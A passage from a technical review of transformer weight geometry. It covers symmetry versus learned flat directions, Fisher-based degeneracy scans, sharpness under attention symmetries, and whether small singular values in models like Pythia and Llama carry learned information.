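A direction can also look dead because the sample lacks the kind of input that uses it. Shirodkar and Narayanan tracked the smallest singular value of the residual stream from block to block. On text, it never fell below its input-embedding level in 12 of the 14 models. The exceptions were two of Google's Gemma 4 models. In the smaller one, E4B, it fell to 3% of that level at block 23 and recovered by the output. In the 31-billion-parameter model, it fell to 3% at block 53 and was still at 5% at the output.

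Gemma 4 models feed images directly into the same residual stream as text, and E4B also takes audio, so Shirodkar and Narayanan repeated the measurement with these inputs. In E4B, the spread along the direction that had looked dead on text rose from 0.20 to 0.39 with images and to 0.54 with images and audio. They conclude that the dip disappears and that the model has no dead direction of its own.

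Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. The smallest singular value at the worst block was 0.20 on text, 0.13 with images, and 0.24 with images and audio. So the direction was idle partly because the sample contained only text, but the stream still had a direction almost as weak even with images and audio.

In the 31-billion-parameter model, images raised the spread along the text-only direction by a factor of 2.8 to 4.9, but a very weak direction remained. Its singular value was 0.013 with about 10 tokens per dimension and 0.020 with about 20. The second value is 7.9 times the rounding limit, so it is small but not zero. The rise with sample size suggests that the estimate had not settled.

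The architecture does not seem to force these values. Gemma 4 uses RMSNorm, but so do six models from the first three Gemma generations, and none of them fell below the embedding's value. Most of the drops in the Gemma 4 models occurred in the feed-forward parts. In the larger model, drops occurred in the feed-forward parts of 40 of the 60 blocks and in the attention parts of 6. Shirodkar and Narayanan ruled out several explanations, including the placement of the normalisation layers and the fine-tuning after pretraining, but did not find the cause.

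## Which flat directions of the loss are symmetries, and which were learned?

A trained transformer has many directions in weight space along which a small step barely changes its predictions. Some are symmetry directions, which every model with that architecture has. Others exist because training shut down a hidden unit or made two units identical. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction for networks with one hidden layer, and attributes part of the flatness of their loss surface to the way weights represent a function. An analyst can compute the symmetry directions from the weights, remove them, and examine what remains.

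### The Fisher matrix is zero along every symmetry direction

Take a smooth path $\theta(s)$ along the orbit that starts at the current weights with velocity $v$. The model makes the same predictions everywhere on this path, so $\log p_{\theta(s)}(y|x)$ does not depend on $s$ for any input $x$ or output $y$. Its derivative at the start is therefore zero:

$$v \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x) = 0$$

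The Fisher value of a direction $v$ is the average square of this derivative:

$$v^T F v = \mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x))^2\big] = 0$$

The proof does not depend on training, so the Fisher value is zero on any text, even for random weights or a half-trained model. It is also zero if the analyst uses the dataset's labels instead of sampling outputs from the model, because the derivative is zero for every $y$.

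### Why the Hessian can give a different answer

The loss $L$ is also constant along the path, so its second derivative is zero. Writing $H$ for the Hessian and $a$ for the path's acceleration at the start, the chain rule gives

$$v^T H v + \nabla L \cdot a = 0$$

The curvature along a symmetry direction is therefore minus the dot product of the loss gradient and the path's acceleration, which is guaranteed to be zero only where the gradient is zero. In the two-weight model $y = a \cdot b \cdot x$ at $(2, 3)$, the path $(2e^s, 3e^{-s})$ has velocity $(2, -3)$ and acceleration $(2, 3)$. If the true slope is 5, the gradient is $(3, 2)$ and the curvature is −12, or −0.92 when the direction is scaled to length one. If the true slope is 7, the gradient changes sign and the scaled curvature is +0.92.

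Weight decay keeps the gradient of the data loss away from zero even when training has fully converged. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, training stops where $\nabla L = -\lambda\theta$. For one head's query–key pair, a path along the orbit is

$$W_Q(s) = W_Q e^{sX}, \qquad W_K(s) = W_K e^{-sX^T}$$

for any $d_{head}$ by $d_{head}$ matrix $X$. Its acceleration is $(W_Q X^2, W_K (X^T)^2)$. Putting this into the formula gives a curvature of exactly $+\lambda$ per unit of squared length if $X$ is symmetric, which means a stretch, and $-\lambda$ if $X$ is antisymmetric, which means a rotation. Adding the penalty's own curvature of $\lambda$ changes these values to $2\lambda$ and 0. The rotation is flat again because rotations do not change the penalty.

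AdamW applies weight decay differently, so these exact values do not carry over to most language models. But those models' gradients are not zero either, so an analyst who counts near-zero Hessian eigenvalues will miss some symmetries and may mistake others for directions of slightly negative curvature. The Fisher matrix avoids this problem. Shirodkar notes that it equals the Hessian of the divergence between the data and the model when the fit is perfect, so the two matrices agree only in that case.

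### Removing the symmetry directions of one head

For a head without rotary encoding, the symmetry directions of the query–key pair are $(W_Q X, -W_K X^T)$, one for each matrix $X$. Suppose an analyst has found a flat direction $(G_Q, G_K)$ and wants to know how much of it is symmetry. The closest symmetry direction minimises

$$\|G_Q - W_Q X\|^2 + \|G_K + W_K X^T\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $X$ to zero gives a linear equation for $X$:

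$$W_Q^T W_Q X + X W_K^T W_K = W_Q^T G_Q - G_K^T W_K$$

Every matrix in this equation is only $d_{head}$ by $d_{head}$. The analyst can solve it in four steps:

1. Compute the right-hand side, $C = W_Q^T G_Q - G_K^T W_K$.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues $W_Q^T W_Q = P\,\mathrm{diag}(p)\,P^T$ and $W_K^T W_K = R\,\mathrm{diag}(r)\,R^T$.
3. Divide each entry of $P^T C R$ by the matching sum of eigenvalues, $Z_{ij} = (P^T C R)_{ij} / (p_i + r_j)$, and set $X = P Z R^T$.
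4. Subtract the symmetry part, which leaves $\tilde G_Q = G_Q - W_Q X$ and $\tilde G_K = G_K + W_K X^T$.

The solution is unique if $W_Q$ or $W_K$ has full rank. The two-weight model is the case $d = d_{head} = 1$. At $(2, 3)$, the direction $(1, 0)$ changes only the first weight. The equation becomes $4X + 9X = 2$, so $X = 2/13$ and the remainder is $(9/13, 6/13)$, which is perpendicular to the symmetry direction $(2, -3)$. The removed part makes up 4/13, or 31%, of the original direction's squared length.

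In the smallest GPT-2, the projection removes 4,096 of the pair's 98,304 dimensions, so a random direction loses about 4% of its squared length. A flat direction that loses nearly all of its squared length is a symmetry direction, while one that loses about 4% overlaps with the symmetry directions no more than a random direction does.

The value–output pair works the same way. Its symmetry directions are $(W_V Y, -Y W_O)$, and the equation is

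$$W_V^T W_V Y + Y W_O W_O^T = W_V^T G_V - G_O W_O^T$$

A head with rotary encoding needs a smaller projection, because each rotary pair allows only a stretch and a turn. These directions are all perpendicular to each other, so no equation is necessary. For pair $i$, let $n_i = \|W_Q^{(i)}\|^2 + \|W_K^{(i)}\|^2$ and write $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ for the sum of entrywise products. The amounts of stretch and turn to remove are

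$$\alpha_i = \frac{\langle W_Q^{(i)}, G_Q^{(i)}\rangle - \langle W_K^{(i)}, G_K^{(i)}\rangle}{n_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\langle W_Q^{(i)}J, G_Q^{(i)}\rangle + \langle W_K^{(i)}J, G_K^{(i)}\rangle}{n_i}$$

and the analyst subtracts $\alpha_i\,(W_Q^{(i)}, -W_K^{(i)}) + \beta_i\,(W_Q^{(i)}J, W_K^{(i)}J)$. For $d_{head} = 64$ this removes 64 dimensions. Applying the full projection to such a head would also discard 4,032 directions that do change its attention scores.

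If a flat direction involves several layers, the analyst also has to remove the rotations of the residual stream and the other symmetries that link layers. These symmetries overlap in weight space, so the projection becomes one large least-squares problem. In a LayerNorm model, every reading matrix has further symmetry directions because its component along the kernel direction is free.

### What the projection leaves

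Wang and Wang describe the same split geometrically in their paper on fiber bundles. They call directions along the orbit vertical and those perpendicular to it horizontal, using the ordinary Euclidean metric to define perpendicular. The Fisher matrix cannot be used to choose the horizontal directions, because under it a symmetry direction has length zero and is perpendicular to every direction.

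The exact gradient of the loss is horizontal because the loss does not change along the orbit. In the projection equation, a gradient has $G_Q = G W_K$ and $G_K = G^T W_Q$, so the two terms on the right cancel and $X = 0$. An analyst can check the code by confirming that it returns $X = 0$ for a gradient. An Adam update fails this check because Adam rescales each entry separately. At $(2, 3)$ the gradient is parallel to $(3, 2)$, but Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so about 4% of its squared length lies along the orbit.

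Wang and Wang also show that this split is generically curved, so a series of purely horizontal steps can return to the original function but end at different weights on the orbit. The analyst therefore has to recompute the projection at every new set of weights.

The projection removes the zero eigenvalues that come from symmetries, but the remaining eigenvalues still depend on where the weights are on the orbit, as in the two-weight model. The number of zero eigenvalues is the same everywhere on the orbit, because an invertible change of the weights cannot change the rank of the Fisher matrix. Subtracting the number of symmetry dimensions from this number gives the number of dimensions of learned degeneracy, if the sample is large enough. With too little text, the Fisher matrix has extra zero eigenvalues, just as a covariance matrix does.

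In a real model, few directions other than symmetries have a Fisher value of exactly zero. Shirodkar's theory preprint cites studies of what physicists call sloppy models, whose Fisher eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. The smallest eigenvalues correspond to directions that the data constrain weakly. These directions are neither symmetries nor learned degeneracies in the strict sense, and when the spectrum has no clear gap, there is no natural cutoff for counting flat directions.

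### Reading the kind of degeneracy from its growth

Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, a single-author preprint from July, proposes a way to recognise learned degeneracies. The method moves the weights a distance $t$ along a suspected flat direction $u$ and measures how the Fisher value grows. If the model's output changes in proportion to $t^k$, the derivative is proportional to $t^{k-1}$, so

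$$u^T F(\theta + tu)\, u \;\propto\; t^{2(k-1)}$$

The number $k$ is the order of the direction. An ordinary direction has order 1 and a constant Fisher value. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the Fisher value rises with slope 2 along a flat direction of order 2 and with slope 4 along one of order 3. The learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity, also depends on the order.

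If training has shut down a hidden unit, so that its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the order depends on the activation function $g$. Moving both sets of weights by an amount proportional to $t$ adds a term proportional to $t\, g(t z)$ to the output, where $z$ depends on the input. Near zero, $g(t z)$ grows in proportion to $t$ for ReLU and GELU, and to $t^2$ for squared ReLU. The output therefore changes as $t^2$ for ReLU and GELU (order 2) and as $t^3$ for squared ReLU (order 3).

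Searching the bottom of the Fisher spectrum for such units does not work well, because the symmetry directions are there too and have even smaller values. Shirodkar instead looks at each layer's input covariance and at the covariance of the gradients at its output, takes the weakest direction of whichever matrix separates it more clearly, and combines these directions into one. The scan then uses 16 step sizes between 0.01 and 0.5, and fits the slope over the range where a straight line fits best. The results match the predictions closely:

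| Network and learned degeneracy | Predicted order | Measured order |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, shut-down units, squared ReLU | 3 | 3.00 |
| Vision transformer, shut-down units, GELU | 2 | 2.02 and 2.03 |
| Convolutional network, shut-down channels, ReLU | 2 | 2.00 |
| Convolutional network, shut-down channels, squared ReLU | 3 | 3.00 |
| Linear networks with 3, 4 and 5 layers, one collapsed mode | 3, 4 and 5 | 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07 |

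The vision transformers are the closest of these to models used in practice. Shirodkar trained six-block versions from scratch on 100 classes of ImageNet, with two strengths of weight decay and three random seeds for each setting. Most of the shut-down directions were combinations of several hidden units, so checking the units one by one would have missed many of them.

The matching orders show that the scan measures what it should, but they are little evidence of what the networks learned, because once a unit has shut down, its order follows from the activation function, whatever the data. The number of shut-down directions is more informative. In the GELU models it was 14 at the weaker weight decay and 100 at the stronger one, while in the squared-ReLU models it was 4 and 2.

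Shirodkar's rules for reading a scan also keep a mismatch from counting against the predictions. Shirodkar attributes a measured order below the predicted one to contamination by another direction, and an order above it to a crossing of several degeneracies. Only a match counts as a learned degeneracy of known order. The claim that the method never returns a wrong order is therefore partly true by construction. The constructed and linear networks provide cleaner evidence because Shirodkar knew the correct order in advance.

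### Learned degeneracies depend on the optimiser

The same preprint tests whether the training method affects these directions. A student network with 64 squared-ReLU units learned to imitate a teacher with 4, which left it with many spare units. With exact targets, SGD, Adam and AdamW shut down spare units completely, and the measured order was close to 3. RMSProp left a weak direction of the same order but did not fully shut down any single unit.

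The optimisers differed more when the targets were noisy. SGD still shut down the spare units at every noise level, and Adam mostly did. AdamW stopped shutting them down at the lowest noise level tested, because its spare units began to fit the noise. A learned degeneracy can therefore reflect the optimiser and the noise in the data as well as the task. Its absence does not mean the task needs every unit.

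Shirodkar also states that ordinary language-model pretraining has not reached the stage where such directions form. If so, the scan would find no learned degeneracy in these models, so its results on small networks and vision models are not yet much evidence about language models.

### The flat directions of a fine-tuned DINOv2

DINOv2 is a vision transformer that Meta pretrained on unlabeled images. Shirodkar fine-tuned its small, 12-block version on the CIFAR-100 image dataset and scanned three kinds of symmetry. The ratios below compare a direction's Fisher value with that of a live direction, an ordinary direction that affects the predictions.

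| Direction | Block | Ratio to a live direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm kernel | 0 | 0.00004 | Flat |
| LayerNorm kernel | 6 | 0.0001 | Flat |
| LayerNorm kernel | 11 | 0.02 | Flat |
| Query–key rotation | 6 | 0.000001 | 2 |
| Value–output rotation | 6 | 0.00005 | 2 |

Four of the five values are between ten thousand and a million times smaller than the value for a live direction. The fifth, for the LayerNorm kernel in the last block, is only about 50 times smaller, a ratio of about 0.02. Under Shirodkar's own rules, a ratio between 0.001 and 0.1 is ambiguous, but the preprint lists this direction as a symmetry.

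The scan tested only part of a symmetry. A change to a reading matrix along the kernel direction needs a matching change to the bias, but the scan moved only the matrix, which adds a constant to the layer's output. Shirodkar attributes the remaining Fisher value to that constant. Moving the bias as well would give a Fisher value of exactly zero. Similarly, the query–key rotation reached its ratio of one in a million only when it included the biases.

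Shirodkar found no shut-down units in the fine-tuned model. In every block, the smallest combined weight norm of any hidden unit was between 44% and 73% of the block's median. But this check only tests units individually, and in the transformers trained from scratch, the shut-down directions were often combinations of units. All the flat directions found in DINOv2 were symmetries, but the model could still have learned degeneracies that this check cannot detect.

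### How a symmetry can look learned

Both rotations in the table rise with slope 2, which is also the slope of a shut-down GELU unit. The reason is that the scan moves in a straight line while the orbit is curved. A straight step along a symmetry direction changes the two matrices to $W_Q(I + tX)$ and $W_K(I - tX^T)$, and their product becomes

$$W_Q (I + tX)(I - tX) W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T - t^2\, W_Q X^2 W_K^T$$

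The product changes in proportion to $t^2$, so the Fisher value along the line also grows as $t^2$. An analyst who looked only at the slope would report a learned degeneracy of order 2. If $X^2 = 0$, the straight line stays on the orbit and the effect disappears, but $X^2$ is never zero for a rotation.

Shirodkar separates the two cases by magnitude. A shut-down unit should rise to the scale of a live direction, while a symmetry should stay far below it. This works for the two rotations in DINOv2, but a simple model shows that it can fail. Consider

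$$y = a_1 b_1 x_1 + a_2 b_2 x_2$$

with $a_1 = b_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = b_2 = 0$, where the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1 and the output noise has variance 1. The first pair is in use and the second is shut down. A straight step of length $t$ along the first pair's symmetry direction gives

$$\Big(2 + \tfrac{t}{\sqrt2}\Big)\Big(2 - \tfrac{t}{\sqrt2}\Big) = 4 - \tfrac{t^2}{2}$$

and increasing both weights of the second pair equally gives a product of $t^2/2$. In both cases the Fisher value is exactly $t^2$, so neither slope nor magnitude can distinguish the symmetry from the learned degeneracy.

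The ratio between a flat direction and a live one also depends on the step size. The live direction of the first pair has a Fisher value of 8, so the values for both flat directions are 80,000 times smaller at $t = 0.01$ but 32 times smaller at $t = 0.5$. A threshold on the ratio is therefore meaningful only with a fixed step size. Shirodkar's table of real models gives magnitudes for the two DINOv2 symmetries but not for the shut-down units, so it does not show how wide the gap between the symmetries and those units would be.

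Following the exact orbit is a more reliable test whenever the analyst knows the symmetry. After solving the projection equation for $X$, the analyst replaces the straight step with

$$W_Q \to W_Q e^{tX}, \qquad W_K \to W_K e^{-tX^T}$$

and runs the model. The product is now unchanged for every $t$, because $e^{tX}e^{-tX} = I$. If the projection accounted for the whole direction, the outputs change only by rounding error even for large steps. In the example with two pairs, the path $(2e^s, 2e^{-s})$ leaves the output alone, while rescaling the second pair does not move it from $(0, 0)$ at all. The test requires one matrix exponential and a few runs of the model, and it needs no threshold on magnitude. Magnitude is still useful for a direction that no known symmetry explains.

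### How a learned direction can look like a symmetry

Shirodkar treats a direction that stays flat throughout the scan as a symmetry, but some learned directions stay flat too, so this rule can also misclassify them as symmetries.

If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the loss. This flat direction is a learned degeneracy with no finite order, because it exists only once training has set the outgoing weights to zero. An untrained unit with non-zero outgoing weights doesn't have it, and a GELU unit has no rescaling symmetry. Shirodkar nevertheless calls the flat direction a symmetry, and uses it to confirm that a unit has shut down.

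If two units are identical, shifting outgoing weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged at every step size, and moving their incoming weights apart changes the output only to second order in the step size. Neither direction would be flat if the units were different.

An example from training is a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition with one of Shirodkar's own optimisers. The gain of one LayerNorm shrank to about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 under the other optimisers. The feed-forward part then received the same input for every token, and the scan showed no order in any direction. Shirodkar identified the cause by checking the gain and the spread of the inputs separately.

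A flat scan therefore cannot show on its own that a direction is a symmetry, but the projection can, because it compares the direction with known symmetries. An untrained model provides a second check, since symmetry directions are present from the start. The number of shut-down directions, by contrast, grew during training in a small transformer, where Shirodkar counted 188 at the first of four checkpoints and 562 at the last. The order of these directions stayed near 3 throughout.

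### Does removing symmetries change training?

If Adam's updates drift along the orbit, an optimiser that controls this drift might train better models. In the preprint on optimisers, Shirodkar splits each update into a part along the orbit and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part keeps Adam's separate scaling for each entry. A second projection then removes any movement along the orbit that this scaling introduces. The part along the orbit gets one shared scale for each symmetry dimension.

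In a 12-layer language model trained well past fitting its data, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 with this optimiser and 5.88 with AdamW. A vision transformer reached a validation loss of 1.71 instead of 2.12. Shirodkar also tested whether the projection has to match the architecture. When the projection allowed only the rotations that rotary encoding permits, a small transformer reached sudden generalisation sooner at the same weight decay. The theory of rotary symmetries predicts this, since a larger projection would treat directions that matter as redundant.

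However, better training is indirect evidence about symmetries, because a new optimiser usually changes several things at once. *Measuring Dead Directions* separates some of these changes for a variant based on Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. In a one-layer transformer, changing how the optimiser equalises these values raised the alignment of shut-down directions with individual units from 0.50 to 0.69. Removing the rotation symmetry added only 0.01, within the variation between seeds. Those models also differed in how soon they generalised, which the preprint attributes to weight decay. The comparison with the rotary projection held weight decay fixed, so it is better evidence than the others, but it still comes from one author's experiments.

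### Sharpness under symmetry

Researchers have long suspected that a model generalises better if its loss is flat around the trained weights. They measure this with sharpness, the largest rise in the loss within a small distance $\rho$:

$$S = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta)$$

Near a minimum, this is about $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In the two-weight model with true slope 6, it is $6.5\rho^2$ at $(2, 3)$ and about $180{,}000\rho^2$ at $(0.01, 600)$, although both settings compute the same function and so generalise equally well.

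Adaptive sharpness fixes this case by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight, which makes the value about $36\rho^2$ everywhere on the orbit. But attention heads also have symmetries that mix weights, and relative changes do not account for these. Take a head with $d = 1$ and $d_{head} = 2$, with $W_Q = W_K = (2, 0)$ and the loss $\tfrac12(W_Q W_K^T - 4)^2$. Its adaptive sharpness is about $16\rho^2$. Rotating both matrices by 45 degrees turns each into $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ and leaves their product unchanged, but the adaptive sharpness falls to about $8\rho^2$.

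Earlier studies had found little or no correlation between sharpness and generalisation in transformers. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that the existing measures fail because they ignore the attention symmetries. Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, also searches for the worst nearby point, but it measures distance with a metric that is the same everywhere on the orbit, considers only horizontal starting directions, and follows geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in the space of distinct functions.

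For attention, da Silva and colleagues approximate these curves with a straight step plus a correction proportional to the square of the step. Without the correction, their measure reduces to the older adaptive ones. They report that the correction is crucial for recovering the correlation with generalisation, and that this correlation is strong for both vision transformers and language models. This supports their explanation, but a correlation across trained models does not show that flatness causes good generalisation.

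After removing the symmetries, researchers must still choose how to measure distance between different functions. Da Silva and colleagues point out that several metrics are compatible with the same symmetry, and they present results for two. The same model can therefore have different values of geodesic sharpness under different metrics, so researchers can compare values between models only if the values were computed with the same metric.

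## Do the remaining small singular values carry learned information?

A trained weight matrix usually has many small singular values besides those that the architecture forces to zero. Some may be left over from random initialisation, while others may have become small through training. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know how many small values would appear by chance.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

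Suppose a matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $m \le n$, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the matrix is large, its singular values $s$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law:

$$p(s) = \frac{\sqrt{(s_+^2 - s^2)(s^2 - s_-^2)}}{\pi \sigma^2 m\, s}, \qquad s_\pm = \sigma(\sqrt{n} \pm \sqrt{m})$$

Apart from small fluctuations, every singular value lies between the edges $s_-$ and $s_+$.

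A small singular value is more surprising in a rectangular matrix than in a square one. In Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, the feed-forward matrix $W_{in}$ is 1,024 by 4,096, so the edges of its singular value distribution before training are $32\sigma$ and $96\sigma$. A value of $10\sigma$ in the trained matrix would have to come from training. The query matrix with all heads stacked is 1,024 by 1,024, so its lower edge is zero, and the density is highest there. About 1.3% of its singular values, or 13 of the 1,024, fall below 1% of the upper edge by chance, so a near-zero value in a square matrix is not evidence of learning.

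The query–key product needs a different baseline, because the entries of a product of two random matrices are not independent. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026) point out in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* that if both matrices are square, the singular values follow a law from the Fuss–Catalan family. This law has a wider bulk than the one for a single square matrix. Its largest value is about 2.6 times the root mean square, compared with 2, and even more of its values are near zero. But real heads are narrow rather than square. In Pythia-410M, an untrained head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have singular values between about $24\sigma$ and $40\sigma$, so the 64 non-zero singular values of their product lie between $576\sigma^2$ and $1{,}600\sigma^2$, with none near zero. The simplest way to get the right baseline for a product is to multiply random matrices of the same shapes.

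The analyst also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the trained matrix, and a few large singular values can distort the estimate. If they hold 20% of the sum of squares in Pythia's $W_{in}$, the variance of the whole matrix overstates the variance of the random part, and the true lower edge is at 28.6 in units of the estimated $\sigma$, not 32. Random singular values between 28.6 and 32 would then look like small outliers. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates $\sigma$ from the median squared singular value instead, which a few large values barely affect. It still describes its threshold as approximate, because trained weights are not Gaussian and can have heavy-tailed spectra.

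### Departures at both ends

In *Small Singular Values Matter* (preprint 2024, final version NeurIPS 2025), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow treat agreement with the Marchenko–Pastur law as a sign of randomness and departures from it as a sign of learning. They found departures among the smallest singular values as well as the largest in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B.

The query, key and value matrices of Pythia and Llama had singular values above the upper edge, while the attention-output matrices mostly stayed within the edges. Singular values below the lower edge appeared in the feed-forward matrices of all three models, except for Llama's $W_{down}$. They also appeared in Llama's key and value matrices, which are not square because several query heads share one key head and one value head.

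To check whether these outliers relate to the data, Staats and colleagues computed the covariance of each matrix's input vectors. They then recorded each input-side singular vector's largest dot product with any eigenvector of that covariance. In BERT's tenth block, this overlap for $W_{in}$ exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and was much lower in between. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.12. The comparison also guards against a badly estimated $\sigma$, because random values that fall below a misplaced edge would have no special relation to the data.

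In block 10 of Pythia, the directions with large singular values already overlapped with the data in every type of matrix after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The directions with small singular values gained most of their overlap late in training, and only in the feed-forward matrices. Staats and colleagues suggest that the model may learn more sophisticated concepts at that stage, but they did not test which concepts these directions carry.

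A high overlap is also limited evidence, because the measure takes the best match among all eigenvectors, including those along which the inputs hardly vary. In BERT and Pythia, one of these is the LayerNorm kernel direction. Weight decay can shrink the part of $W_{in}$ along this direction, which would produce a small singular value with a large overlap even if no feature was learned there. This could explain one such value per matrix, but not a group of them.

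### Which results survive a change of weights?

The results for attention matrices depend on the arbitrary basis inside each head. Staats and colleagues conclude that the attention-output matrices ($W_O$) stay close to their random initialization and carry little learned information. But a change of basis can move all the stretching from each head's $W_V$ into $W_O$, which would make $W_O$ appear more structured and $W_V$ less so.

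These matrices also stack all the heads of a layer, so part of the difference between values and outputs may come from how the heads overlap, even if each head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ are perfectly balanced.

Feed-forward matrices have no such bases, so fewer symmetries can change their singular values. The table shows the main ones for weights that the analyst has not folded or centred.

| Matrix | Values below the lower edge? | What can still change its spectrum |
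|---|---|---|
| Stacked query matrix, Pythia and Llama | Impossible, the edge is zero | Bases inside the heads, gain |
| Stacked key and value matrices, Llama | Yes | Bases inside the heads, gain |
| $W_{in}$, Pythia | Yes | Gain, LayerNorm kernel direction |
| $W_{out}$, Pythia | Yes | A constant added to each row |
| $W_{gate}$, Llama | Yes | Gain |
| $W_{up}$, Llama | Yes | Gain, scale of the hidden units |
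| $W_{down}$, Llama | Little or no sign | Scale of the hidden units |

Pythia's $W_{out}$ gives the most reliable result. Its input comes from the hidden units, so no gain affects it, and the only remaining symmetry is adding constants that every later LayerNorm subtracts. This is a rank-1 change to the matrix, so it can push at most one additional singular value below the lower edge. The small outliers in $W_{out}$ therefore cannot all be symmetry artifacts. However, the overlap with the data appeared in block 10 but not in block 15, so the pattern does not hold throughout the model.

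### Removing parts of the spectrum

A more direct test is to delete the small singular values and measure the damage. Staats and colleagues ranked the singular values of each Pythia matrix and divided them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured perplexity on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity a lot. In $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum. In the attention-output matrices, only a few singular values had much effect.

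A direction with a small singular value can matter if the inputs vary strongly along it. Its contribution to the output variance is the squared singular value times the input variance along that direction. If the input variance is 100 times the usual and the singular value is a fifth of the usual, the contribution is $100/25 = 4$ times the usual, so setting that singular value to zero removes more output variance than zeroing an average one.

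Staats and colleagues offer a related explanation for why this happens mainly in non-square matrices. All the singular values of such a matrix start well above zero, so training can weaken a direction without eliminating it. In a square matrix, many singular values start near zero and most stay there. The final version of their paper adds a linear random-matrix model that shows how vectors with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones.

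### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, and removed a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left accuracy within the variation between five random seeds, but removing it after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. Removing the largest tenth reduced accuracy in both cases, and after fine-tuning it brought the model close to random guessing. According to the final version of the paper, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning.

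The February 2025 preprint concluded that fine-tuning refines the model mainly through its small singular values. The experiment does not establish this, because fine-tuning can repair the damage when these values are removed beforehand, but no training follows when they are removed afterward. A fairer comparison would give both models the same amount of training after the removal. The Pythia experiment also shows that small singular values can matter in a model that has not been fine-tuned.

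Other fine-tuning studies disagree on where the changes occur. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) found that full fine-tuning mainly amplifies the largest singular values and leaves the rest largely intact. This does not contradict the BoolQ result, since a direction can be necessary for a task without fine-tuning having changed its singular value. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, an unreviewed personal project on the small DistilBERT model, found that the smallest values are critical early in fine-tuning and matter less after longer training.

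Learned information can also be unwanted. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) examined the difference between fine-tuned and original weights in three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Keeping only the largest singular values of this difference made the models rely less on misleading cues in four classification tasks and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. These are singular values of the weight change, not of the weights themselves, so the finding does not bear directly on the BoolQ dispute. But it shows that the low end of a spectrum can contain learned behaviour even when removing it barely changes accuracy.

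The February preprint also warned that pruning an aligned model could destroy its alignment, the training that makes it behave as its developers intend. Neither BoolQ nor the perplexity test measures alignment, so this is still a conjecture.

### The smallest directions of the unembedding

The unembedding is a better place to test small singular values because only the softmax comes after it, so no later layer can compensate for a change. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, a single-author preprint, Xu (2026) removes the symmetry artifacts before testing by folding in the final gain, centring over the vocabulary and taking out the LayerNorm direction in models that have one.

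Xu tested ten models without instruction tuning: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models. Each model predicted the next token throughout 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens each. Xu used 512 documents to calculate the average final hidden state and the other 1,024 for the tests.

The experiment has three steps:

1. Sort the singular directions of the unembedding by singular value and divide them into twenty bands, so that the bottom band holds the 5% with the smallest values.
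2. In each test document, replace the hidden state's component in one band with the average component from the 512 calibration documents.
3. Make the same replacement in eight random subspaces of the same dimension, and rescale each of these changes to the length of the band's change.

The replacement removes whatever distinguished the document in that band and leaves the rest of its hidden state unchanged. Xu also keeps fixed the scale of the final normalisation, so the band can affect the prediction only through the logits.

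### Two ways to measure a change

Xu compares two measures of each change. The logit distance is the squared length of the change in the centred logits, $D = \|\delta\ell\|^2$. The prediction change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, $K = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$. For small changes, $K$ is approximately

$$F = \tfrac12 \sum_t p_t \Big(\delta\ell_t - \sum_{t'} p_{t'}\,\delta\ell_{t'}\Big)^2$$

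$D$ counts every token in the vocabulary equally, whereas $F$ weights each token by its probability.

In Xu's example, a model predicts the next word after "She poured the milk into the" and gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising the logit of "cup" by $\varepsilon$ and lowering that of "glass" by $\varepsilon$ gives $D = 2\varepsilon^2$ and $F = \varepsilon^2/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the logit distance is 0.02, but "cup" rises to 55% and "glass" falls to 45%. The same change to two very improbable tokens gives the same logit distance but has almost no effect on the prediction.

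A large logit distance can also be harmless. If half of the logits in a 50,000-token vocabulary rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, the logit distance is 500, 25,000 times larger than in the first case. But if "cup" and "glass" are both in the half that rises, the choice between them stays the same.

The singular value of a direction measures only its logit distance. If $a_i$ is the pattern of logit changes that belongs to singular direction $i$, scaled to length one, then a small step along this direction has

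$$\frac{F}{D} = \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(a_i)$$

where the variance weights tokens by their probabilities. The singular value has cancelled out. A direction has a small singular value if the vocabulary as a whole varies little along it, but the few plausible tokens may still vary a lot.

### What the bottom band does

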